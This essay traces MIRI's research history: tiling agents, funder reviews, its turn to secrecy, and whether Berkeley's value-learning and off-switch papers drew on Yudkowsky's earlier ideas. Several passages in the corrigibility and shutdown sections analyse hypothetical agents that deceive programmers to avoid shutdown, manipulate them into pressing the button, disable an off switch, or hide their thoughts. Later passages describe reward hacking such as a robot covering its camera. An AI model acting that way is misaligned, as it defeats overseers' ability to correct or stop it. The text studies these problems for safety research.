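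*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) sets out the problem for mathematicians in about 20,000 words. An agent "tiles" if it approves building very similar agents with similar goals, as one tile follows another across a floor. Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and other workshop participants found partial ways around the obstacle, but no full solution.

The problem met the demand for formal results because it is exact and anyone who knows logic can work on it. However, it applies only to agents that act solely on proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Armstrong noticed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities avoid it. He did not show how such agents could come to trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketched some basic results on that question twelve years later. Demski had taken part in the 2013 workshops and later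 worked at MIRI, so this follow-up came from the same circle.

Machine-learning systems rarely prove anything before they act, so a researcher who built them could accept everything Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wrote and still have no reason to cite it.

### Papers in reviewed venues

In 2014 MIRI's papers began to appear at workshops and conferences that computer scientists follow. In a paper for an AAAI workshop that year, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show how programs that can read each other's code could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other. Another AAAI workshop, in January 2015, included "Corrigibility", a paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong about AI systems that let their makers correct them. The same year Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar published a paper at a conference on interactive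 theorem proving, the use of software to check mathematical proofs.

Two papers appeared in 2016 at UAI, a selective conference on reasoning under uncertainty. Jan Leike wrote one with Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, on how players can learn to predict one another when each is as complex as the rest. Laurent Orseau of the AI company DeepMind wrote the other with Armstrong, whose main post was at the Future of Humanity Institute. Their paper was about agents that people can safely interrupt.

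MIRI was proudest of its work on "logical induction", part of which it presented in 2017 at a conference on rationality and knowledge. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows. But a computer that has not worked out a distant digit of pi should assign a probability of about one in ten to its being a 7. Scott Garrabrant and his co-authors imagined a market in which simple programs trade bets on mathematical claims. They showed how to set the prices so that no such program can win without limit while risking only a limited amount. Over time, the prices behave like sensible probabilities.

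These venues were respectable, but most were outside the main machine-learning conferences, and the AAAI workshops were easier to get into than AAAI itself.

Nobody seems to have published a count of these papers' citations by the citing researchers' fields. The best substitute is Soares's admission in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that "ML researchers aren't running around using logical induction or functional decision theory." (Functional decision theory is a successor to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.) Soares had good reason to report wide use if he knew of any. He added that the theories were not meant to be practical yet, because MIRI wrote them to clear up its own confusions about ideas such as "optimization".

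The 2016 workshop paper that modelled Omohundro's drives mathematically also came from inside the Institute. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wrote it, so it does not show that other AI researchers had taken up the idea.

Soares partly blamed the form of academic publishing. He knew of no AI venue where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something. The clearer view usually sounds obvious once stated, so it is hard to present as an achievement. He apologised that his papers for academics did a poor job of explaining what had puzzled him in the first place.

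### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell, asked MIRI for five of its best recent papers or results, to judge the new work directly. Eight academics, seven of them computer science professors, reviewed the written work, as did four technical advisers: Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah. Daniel Dewey, who had proposed the value learner in 2011 and now worked for the funder, spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's research mattered. He and Christiano also assessed an unpublished result on logical induction. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their views.

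The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive. The advisers compared everything they had reviewed with what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They made an exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which an outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy had trouble finding even one outsider qualified to review it. Very good work can be so specialised that hardly anyone is in a position to cite it.

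The advisers were also unconvinced that the research mattered much to safety. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Stigma can hardly explain these judgements. Dewey had been an associate of the Institute, Christiano had worked with MIRI, and all four advisers cared about AI safety. But Amodei and Steinhardt had already disagreed with Yudkowsky about method in 2013, and Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. MIRI had also predicted that, even if it had made real progress, reviewers would not be impressed without longer discussions than they had time for. That may be true, but most people who might cite a paper have even less time for it than a paid reviewer.

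One of Open Philanthropy's reservations was about how MIRI dealt with other researchers. It believed that MIRI had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI, but it gave no examples. If Open Philanthropy was right, the stigma remained three years after the name change because it now came from the organisation itself and how it communicated.

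Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, while full support would have been about $1.5 million a year. Its reasons for the grant included MIRI's early work on what Open Philanthropy called the value alignment problem. MIRI had written about the problem in depth in 2001, when few others were paying attention to it. MIRI (2016) called the grant its largest so far.

### The dispute of 2018

A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* announced a grant of $3.75 million over three years. Its short explanation relied on an anonymous expert who thought highly of the logical induction paper.

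A philosopher of science who signed herself Dunja objected to the grant on an online forum for effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and time. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy* (2018), she noted that MIRI's website listed no journal article since 2015, and that no journal had published the logical induction paper in two years. She thought a panel of experts should decide on a grant of this size. She had asked Open Philanthropy for its criteria, and it replied that it did not have permission to share the expert's reasoning.

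A commenter who had once begun a study of MIRI's publications replied to Dunja that she should also count conference papers. He pointed to the conference version of logical induction and two UAI papers, though he noted that people with no formal position at MIRI had written one of the UAI papers. From a rough comparison with Norwegian computer scientists, he had estimated a norm of half a paper to one paper per person per year, and MIRI's peer-reviewed technical work seemed to him about on par. Dunja answered that a few papers in two or three years was still a poor return, and that groups with much smaller grants did better.

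If the commenter's estimate is right, MIRI no longer published unusually little for its size, a clear change from the record Alexander defended in 2014. But Alexander and the commenter mainly counted papers, and neither gave figures for MIRI's citations, which Dunja proposed as a more objective measure.

Other supporters rejected the measure. One argued, much as Alexander's friends had in 2014, that MIRI existed partly to free people from the pressure to publish. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison (2018)*, a guide for donors, described MIRI's subject as mathematics that academics are unlikely to produce. That may be a good reason to fund MIRI, but it also suggests why few academics were writing papers that could cite its work.

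### What else changed at the same time

AI and the discussion of its risks were changing while MIRI turned to mathematics. Neural networks had begun to beat older methods of recognising images in 2012, and deep learning soon took over much of AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and reached a far larger audience than any of MIRI's papers. By then, Russell was raising AI risk with colleagues at AI conferences. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, brought AI researchers and people worried about AI risk together in Puerto Rico. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the non-profit then invited research proposals under a $10 million programme funded by Elon Musk, and planned to award about $6 million in the first round. Researchers could now get funding for safety work without involving MIRI.

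These events make it impossible to credit MIRI's new methods with the general growth of interest in AI safety. But not all of them were independent of MIRI. Its staff spent more than 100 hours in 2013 alone commenting on drafts of Bostrom's book, and that work does not count toward MIRI's citations.

Soares argued that concern about AI spread among machine-learning scientists only after its advocates had clarified their own thinking, because good scientists can tell when someone's concepts are incoherent. By 2018 a newcomer could avoid years of confusion by reading Bostrom. On this view, the Institute's early obscurity was partly its own fault, and clearer writing did more than theorems to end it. However, Bostrom's book came out during the technical progress that Selman thought had mattered most.

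Nearly all the events of these years should have helped MIRI, so they give some evidence about the rival explanations. More people cared about the subject, more money was available, and the organisation had a blander name and formal papers in reviewed venues. Yet by Soares's own account, machine-learning researchers still made no use of its main theories, so peer review and mathematics were not enough to get them to adopt its work.

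The workshops and formal papers may still have been necessary. By mid-2014 Muehlhauser was hearing that AI researchers had begun to ask what the technical agenda was and what their students could do about it. The Institute of 2005 would have had nothing to offer them. By the end of 2014 MIRI did have an agenda, but it was mostly about logic and idealised reasoners, while the researchers who were asking mostly trained neural networks. Open Philanthropy complained in a 2016 review that only one recently hired member of staff, Taylor, had much hands-on experience of machine learning. MIRI had announced a second agenda closer to machine learning in May that year, but had done very little work on it by the time of the review.

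What happened after 2013 is therefore evidence against the idea that publishing in the wrong places was the main obstacle for AI researchers. It fits better with Steinhardt's view that researchers want a next step they can take with their own tools. This conclusion rests on testimony and one funder's review, however, and a proper count of citations by field could change it.

### From secrecy to public argument

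MIRI ended the experiment in November 2018. In the *2018 Update*, Soares announced that most new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning it would stay inside MIRI unless someone specifically decided to release it. One reason was that ideas for making AI safe might also help people build more powerful AI, and nobody could tell in advance which ones would. Researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas for this reason, and they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had promised to keep the discussion private.

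Soares also thought outsiders gained little from what MIRI published. He kept meeting people who had read some of the papers and deeply misunderstood their purpose. He compared MIRI's results to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who discovered much about electricity and magnetism but took hundreds of pages to record it. Other scientists could sensibly wait for James Clerk Maxwell to reduce those discoveries to a few equations. Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

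In 2013 MIRI had chosen mathematics partly because it would interest academics. Five years later Soares wrote that MIRI wanted only to make progress on the problem itself, not to change the field of machine learning. Most of its research was private by then, so citations were no longer a good measure of it. MIRI still published a few papers, and in late 2018 it was expecting one on "inner alignment", the problem that a trained system may pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. It also continued to receive funding, including more than $2.6 million over two years from Open Philanthropy (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

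A large research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, and MIRI scaled back in 2022. MIRI (2025) described its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research, although it had spent years of that period mostly on outreach. It then changed course again, and has since mainly tried to warn the public and politicians about superhuman AI. MIRI (2024) told its supporters in June 2024 that it had parted ways with its remaining researchers on the theory of agents, though it still pays for a little technical work.

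In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* non-fiction list. MIRI spent about $7.1 million that year and had roughly seven people working on communications. A separate team drafted an international agreement to halt superintelligence development.

That team has taken MIRI back to a leading machine-learning conference. In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) listed six new papers on AI governance for a workshop at ICML. It also introduced a daily AI news service, which covers jobs and privacy as well as extinction in the hope of reaching readers who do not yet worry about extinction.

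Soares, now MIRI's president, thinks AI is more likely than not to wipe out humanity within ten years, Gioino reported in October 2026 in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He wants governments to stop companies from training general-purpose AI and wants researchers to work on specialised uses such as cancer research, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings* (2026). By early December, the latest posts on MIRI's website were mostly policy memos and appeals to the public, including one on whether anyone could still switch off a rogue AI.

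## Whether later academic work rediscovered the ideas or borrowed them

In 2016, while MIRI was trying to interest academics in its mathematics, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote two papers about machines that are unsure what people want. Such a machine has a reason to ask questions and to let people switch it off. Yudkowsky had made a similar proposal fifteen years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI*, which neither paper cites. A supporter of the Institute could conclude that academics ignored the idea until it became respectable and then took it without credit.

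The resemblance has other possible explanations. The Berkeley researchers may never have seen Yudkowsky's version and may have rediscovered the idea independently. They may have absorbed it from conversations or other people's books without knowing its origin, which would be uncredited influence even if nobody acted dishonestly. Or they may have credited a later author who put the same idea in a form that was easier to cite.

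The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that rediscovery was the normal course of science. In a 1961 paper he reported that he and Elinor Barber had examined 264 discoveries that two or more people had made independently, 179 of them by exactly two. He argued that once the necessary knowledge exists and enough people are working on a problem, several of them are likely to solve it.

Merton also described "obliteration by incorporation", in which an idea becomes so familiar that people use it without naming its author, as engineers use calculus without citing Newton. He noticed that readers tend to credit an idea to the recent author whose work introduced them to it, and compared this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which a later scribe has written over an earlier text.

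Several kinds of evidence help to show whether later authors rediscovered an idea or borrowed it. Reference lists show whom they credited, acknowledgements show whom they talked to, and records of meetings show that they had the chance to hear the idea. An unusual term or example that appears in both texts is better evidence of borrowing, since two people rarely invent the same one. Authors' own accounts also help, though people often forget where they got an idea.

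A missing citation proves little by itself. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considered machines that are uncertain about their goals. It cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter but not *Creating Friendly AI*, his 2001 treatment of the subject, even though he was one of the paper's four authors. If he did not think the 2001 document needed citing, its absence from other people's papers cannot show that they borrowed from it and concealed this.

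### Uncertainty about goals

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky warned against an AI whose goal is whatever its memory stores under the name "Friendliness", because the AI could replace the contents with something easier to achieve. He wrote that its stated goals should instead be "probabilistic hypotheses about an external referent", meaning guesses about something outside the AI.

An AI with such goals gains by asking its programmers. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the AI does not know whether Friendliness is X or Y. It has a 90 per cent chance of choosing correctly if it asks the programmers and a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. In another, a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, so the plan has an 81 per cent chance of being Friendly (0.9 × 0.9). The AI cannot know what its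 description is missing, but it can work out that it is more likely to get that part right if it keeps receiving information, so it has a reason not to cut itself off from the programmers.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a range of possible goals and narrows them down by watching what the person does.

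The paper's name comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's goal from their behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in simply applying this method to a household robot. One was that a robot that watched its owner in the morning would learn to want coffee itself, which the owner does not want. So they gave the robot one permanent aim, to maximise the person's reward, and let it learn what the reward is. This is very close to Yudkowsky's distinction between Friendliness and the AI's current description of it.

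The other flaw is that the usual method assumes the person performs the task as well as possible, without considering that the robot is learning from them, which is often a poor way to teach. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents, unknown to the robot. She makes two items while it watches, and it can then make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If she makes two staples, worth $1.02, the robot infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each, worth two cents less, it infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth $50.

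Yudkowsky's document had nothing like this analysis of teaching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that their game can be converted into a planning problem for a single agent, because the person's goal is the only secret. That problem is still hard, but much less so than finding the best joint plan for two players with private information, which is usually extraordinarily slow. In a simulation with 500 randomly chosen goals, the robot did better on all three of their measures after demonstrations meant to teach than after expert ones, although the person in these tests was also a program.

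The 2001 document covers problems that the game in the 2016 paper leaves out. The woman in the paper's example knows exactly what she values, whereas Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would get Friendliness right even if every programmer had it wrong. He was also writing about a machine that rewrites its own code. But someone who knew only the 2001 document could not have written the 2016 paper's proofs.

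The paper opens with a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". It cites Bostrom's 2014 book for the long-term importance of the problem. Most of its technical references are to robotics, machine learning and economics, including research on how employers can give employees the right incentives. It cites nothing by the Institute or MIRI, and its acknowledgments name only its funders.

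Much of the idea already existed in that mainstream literature. Russell had published on inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, three years before *Creating Friendly AI*. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir gave the learning program a probability for each possible reward, and Alan Fern and colleagues had designed digital assistants that treated the user's goal as uncertain. Someone who combined these lines of research could reach the cooperative game without help from Yudkowsky.

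Russell's textbook discusses Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, so he did know the Institute's work. Bostrom's book, which the Berkeley paper cites, explains value learning at length and uses Dewey's formula. The Berkeley paper's use of paperclips may be a nod to Bostrom's paperclip machine. An idea could have passed from the Institute through Dewey and Bostrom to Berkeley, with each author citing only the one before.

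Russell's own account doesn't involve any of these texts. According to Pocketmags' *AI and Uncertainty*, he was on the Paris Metro one winter evening in 2014, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* on his way to a choir rehearsal, when it struck him that people should build AI to support moments like that one. The story explains what moved him, but not where every part of the theory came from. It also leaves the order of events unclear, because that evening could have been before or after Bostrom's book came out that summer.

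Independent development from Russell's earlier research is therefore the better-supported explanation, perhaps with some encouragement from Bostrom. Nothing in the paper's terms or examples points to *Creating Friendly AI* itself. The paper uses its field's usual terms, such as rewards and beliefs, rather than supergoals or external reference. Russell also popularised the phrase "value alignment", and MIRI adopted "alignment" from him in place of its earlier term, "Friendly AI".

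### Accepting shutdown

The idea of controlling a machine by switching it off is much older than the Institute. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Building a machine that will allow people to switch it off is a harder problem.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote mostly about correction. He thought that safeguards on an AI able to modify itself would last only if the AI agreed to them. He argued that a young AI would recommend precautions for another untested AI, so it should recommend the same ones for itself. In his view, a safeguard that hampers a Friendly AI slightly and an unFriendly one greatly is worth having whenever there is a real chance that something has gone wrong.

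Yudkowsky described correction as a cycle in which the programmers observe the AI, compare its idea of Friendliness with their own better one, and change it. An AI that understood the value of this cycle could work out further rules for itself, such as "Don't disable the interface that lets programmers make changes". He admitted that the programmers might be mistaken, in which case a Friendly AI would do well to hide its thoughts from them. But he thought a fault in the AI was more likely and more disastrous, so a young AI should expect to be wrong whenever it feels justified in hiding something.

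These passages give the main reasons for an AI to accept interference, but they don't state a precise problem that someone else could solve. Omohundro's chess robot of 2008 made the danger easier to grasp. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed a technical remedy. LessWrong's *Utility indifference* calls this the "first proposal ever floated for solving the shutdown problem", and adds that it did not succeed. The credit to Armstrong is notable because Yudkowsky founded LessWrong.

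MIRI's *New paper* (2014), posted on 18 October, announced a report on corrigibility by Soares, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, with Armstrong. They call a system corrigible if it at least tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, does not deceive its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports the damage, and ensures that any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

Soares and colleagues studied a simple case with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers decide whether to press the button, and the agent acts again. The agent scores points for doing its normal job if they don't press the button, and for shutting down if they do. Suppose the job is worth 10 points. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent has a reason to deceive the programmers so they don't press the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it has a reason to misbehave so they do.

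Armstrong's remedy was to make the agent indifferent. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives a correction whenever someone presses the button:

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

Here *a* is the agent's first action, N is its score for the normal job, S is its score for shutting down, and E means the average it expects. The correction adds enough to the shutdown score that the agent expects the same total from either outcome, so it will not sacrifice anything to make either one more likely.

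They proved that this removes the simple motive to interfere with the button, but they also showed that the agent won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. It can also behave very strangely, arranging for its own button to be pressed. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses its button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then go unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score under this rule would be 10, and the agent builds the arm.

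They had also considered making the agent uncertain about its goals, as Yudkowsky had proposed in 2001, but thought this was unlikely to be enough. An AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would study the question. But if its programmers objected to it drugging anyone, it would resist, because it was never uncertain about the instruction itself.

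The Berkeley researchers took the route that *Corrigibility* had doubted. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three choices. It can act at once and bypass the person, it can switch itself off, or it can announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to press the off switch. What the robot expects to gain by waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

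U is the action's value to the person, which the robot does not know for certain. π(U) is the chance that the person lets the robot go ahead when the value is U. E again means the average over everything the robot thinks possible. max(E[U], 0) is the expected value of the better option between acting at once and switching itself off.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6. Acting at once is worth 2 on average (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6), and switching itself off is worth 0. The robot can also wait for the person to decide whether to switch it off. If the person always decides correctly, the plan goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 5, which is 3 more than acting at once. If the person decides wrongly 40 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 1.8 (0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 6), so the robot does better by acting at once.

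The general theorem in "The Off-Switch Game" assumes a perfectly rational person, who never gives the robot a reason to disable the switch. If the robot thinks its plan might be either good or bad, it strictly prefers to wait. A robot that is certain of its plan gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person can make mistakes. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. The paper also shows that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be of little use.

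Yudkowsky's argument that asking raises the AI's chance of being right from 50 to 90 per cent rests on the same principle, a standard result in decision theory that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel between their work and this result. I. J. Good, the statistician who had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, published a well-known proof of the result in 1967. Two people who knew the principle could easily apply it independently to the control of machines.

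The later version adds a good deal. It models the other person as a player whose choices carry information, gives exact conditions under which the robot will wait, and measures how much human error weakens its reason to wait. Yudkowsky had compared the chance of a faulty AI with the chance of faulty programmers, but he had no formula for when one outweighs the other.

"The Off-Switch Game" credited MIRI for the shutdown problem. It described its model as "similar in spirit" to that of Soares and colleagues, explained how the two differed, and adopted their word "corrigible". It also cited Omohundro's paper and a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong. So the charge of uncredited borrowing fails, at least for the formal shutdown problem. The paper did not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, but it did cite a recent and more exact statement from the same organisation.

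The Berkeley paper, "The Off-Switch Game," did not fully answer the objection about drugs. It acknowledged that its model makes the person at the switch the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, get the information there and then decide for itself. The two groups therefore disagreed about whether uncertainty about what people want is enough to make a robot accept being switched off. Since MIRI had argued against relying on that uncertainty, the paper cannot simply be MIRI's proposal in better notation.

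Later researchers have credited different texts. *Shutdown-seeking AI*, by Goldstein and Robinson (2024), proposes building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. It answers the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, and attributes that worry to Soares and colleagues. By contrast, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the Berkeley game and calls an earlier paper on it the original. Its main result is that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Neither attribution goes back to 2001. This looks like Merton's palimpsest, but it is not very unfair to Yudkowsky, because the precise problem each paper took up did date from the work it credits.

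### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The best-documented contact between MIRI and mainstream researchers is part of the background to a third 2016 text, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper illustrates five research problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish sooner, or cover its own camera so that it sees no mess. It might need to judge which objects are rubbish when it can seldom ask, stick a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting, or use methods on a factory floor that are safe only in an office.

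Three of the six authors knew MIRI well. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt had debated strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on 27 October 2013, when Amodei was still doing postdoctoral research in biophysics. At the start of the transcript, which MIRI later released, Karnofsky explained that he had called the meeting because he often complained to Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's strategy. Paul Christiano had even closer ties to MIRI, which listed him as a research associate in its review of 2013 and counted him, with Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, among the workshop participants who already knew the open problems well.

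"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists 170 references, including Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, five papers by MIRI's researchers and Dewey's paper on value learning. Amodei and colleagues also cited a 2012 *LessWrong* post in which Armstrong asked for help with the mathematics of AI that has little impact on its surroundings, and said that the post had discussed a version of their vase problem. They were evidently willing to credit informally published work when they knew they had drawn on it. They thanked Karnofsky, Dewey, Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Yudkowsky's former collaborator Marcello Herreshoff, among many others, for discussions and comments.

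The paper did not cite *Creating Friendly AI*, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* or *Corrigibility*. For the problem of a machine that stops people from shutting it down, it cited the Berkeley work and Orseau and Armstrong. Credit for a problem that MIRI had helped to define thus went to later papers, one of them still unfinished. Its authors certainly knew of MIRI, so they most likely cited the newer papers because those were closer to machine learning.

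"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also kept some distance from MIRI. It put MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and described MIRI's work as being at "a more philosophical level" than its own. It named an essay by Steinhardt and a series of posts by Christiano, both published online, as inspiration for parts of the paper. Christiano had spent years in discussion with MIRI, so some of MIRI's influence could have reached the paper through him and been credited to him.

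This kind of contact proves that the authors had heard many of MIRI's arguments, but not that their five problems came from those arguments. The problems also have different histories. At the 2013 meeting, Yudkowsky warned that an AI could behave well in 10,000 simulations and still fail in the real world, because the real world is not a random draw from the same set of cases. This resembles the paper's fifth problem, the cleaning robot on the factory floor. But the resemblance is no evidence of borrowing, because statisticians had been publishing on the subject since at least 2000, the paper cites them, and Steinhardt worked in the field.

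Influence is more plausible for the robot that covers its camera. Amodei and colleagues called this "reward hacking" and described it as a more general form of "wireheading", a word Yudkowsky had used in 2001 and Hibbard, Dewey and others had used since. According to MIRI's summary of the 2013 meeting, Amodei and Steinhardt had thought failures like that of Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI implausible. Less than three years later, they included a milder, related failure among their five problems.

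They may have come to accept part of Yudkowsky's view, or they may have developed their own version from experience with learning programs. The summary records what they thought in 2013, and the paper doesn't explain what changed. They did say that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to unnecessary speculation. A robot doesn't need superintelligence to cover its camera, and researchers could study the same behaviour in programs they already had.

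Both this paper and *Corrigibility* also cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an electronic oscillator. The program produced a circuit that acted as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Bostrom's book describes the same experiment. The shared example suggests that people worried about AI were reading the same things, but it cannot show who borrowed it from whom.

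The meeting explains the paper's form better than it explains the contents. Amodei and Steinhardt argued that a description in plain English is enough to get academics started, because academics know how to make a problem exact once they understand it. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on this. He believed MIRI would have to solve perhaps half or four-fifths of each problem before handing it to anyone else. Amodei was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about how easily people could be won over to safety.

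*Concrete Problems* follows Amodei and Steinhardt's advice. It describes each problem mostly in words, reviews the existing research and suggests experiments that a student could try. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) calls it a "commonly cited taxonomy", though it also criticises the fit between the problems and real cases. The paper had advantages that MIRI lacked, including authors at Google and OpenAI and researchers who were ready to listen, so its success doesn't prove that the method alone would have worked in 2005. But the method owed little to MIRI, which had argued for a different approach.

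### Claims of priority

Public disputes about who had the ideas first have been rare. Nobody at MIRI seems to have publicly accused Russell or his colleagues of taking Yudkowsky's idea. It would have been odd for MIRI to claim credit, since its paper *Corrigibility* had already described uncertainty about goals as an inadequate solution.

Bill Hibbard came closer to complaining in his 2019 essay, which compared Russell's *Human Compatible* with his own neglected 2012 paper. But Hibbard's early work on value learning also weakens any claim that Yudkowsky was the only source of the ideas.

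People have often publicly credited the Institute with raising the problem, as Open Philanthropy did when it explained its 2016 grant, and credited others with particular results. A researcher who agrees can still write a technical paper without citing Yudkowsky, because the paper builds on someone else's theorem or algorithm.

### The Institute's own forerunners

The same questions apply to Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser had found earlier academic research on every open problem in Friendly AI that Yudkowsky had described, and he listed examples in a footnote to MIRI's review of 2013:

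| Problem in Friendly AI | Earlier academic work that Muehlhauser found |
|---|---|
| What people would want if they knew more and thought better | Rawls, 1971; Harsanyi, 1982; Railton, 1986; Rosati, 1995 |
| Decisions by an agent that takes account of its own decision process | Spohn, 2003 and 2005 |
| Self-improvement that keeps the properties its makers want | Schmidhuber, 2003 and 2009 |
| Cooperation between agents that reason alike | Rapoport, 1966; Hofstadter, 1985 |
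| Limits on an AI's independence until people can trust it | Research on "adjustable autonomy", including Pynadath and Tambe, 2002 |
| Learning by a machine that is itself part of the world it studies | Orseau and Ring, 2011 and 2012 |

Some of the parallels are close. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, and Railton took that wish as a guide to what is good for the actual Lonnie. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2004 with his example of Fred and the diamond.

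The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also anticipated part of Yudkowsky's approach to Newcomb's Problem. He included the agent's own decision process in his model of the situation, while most causal decision theorists had considered only the act and its effects. Yudkowsky had arrived at timeless decision theory by about 2005, so the two were working on similar ideas at almost the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that such overlaps are common in science.

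A supporter who took missing citations as evidence that the Berkeley papers borrowed their ideas would have to suspect Yudkowsky too, since *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does not mention Railton. But it is much more likely that Yudkowsky rediscovered the ideas independently. He coined his own terms, whereas someone who had copied the philosophers would probably have used theirs, or at least have known their objections.

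Muehlhauser did not think these forerunners made the Institute's work pointless. He wrote that earlier researchers had not found good solutions to the problems of Friendly AI and mostly had not been trying to. Yudkowsky combined these scattered questions into the single practical problem of how to build a powerful machine that is safe.
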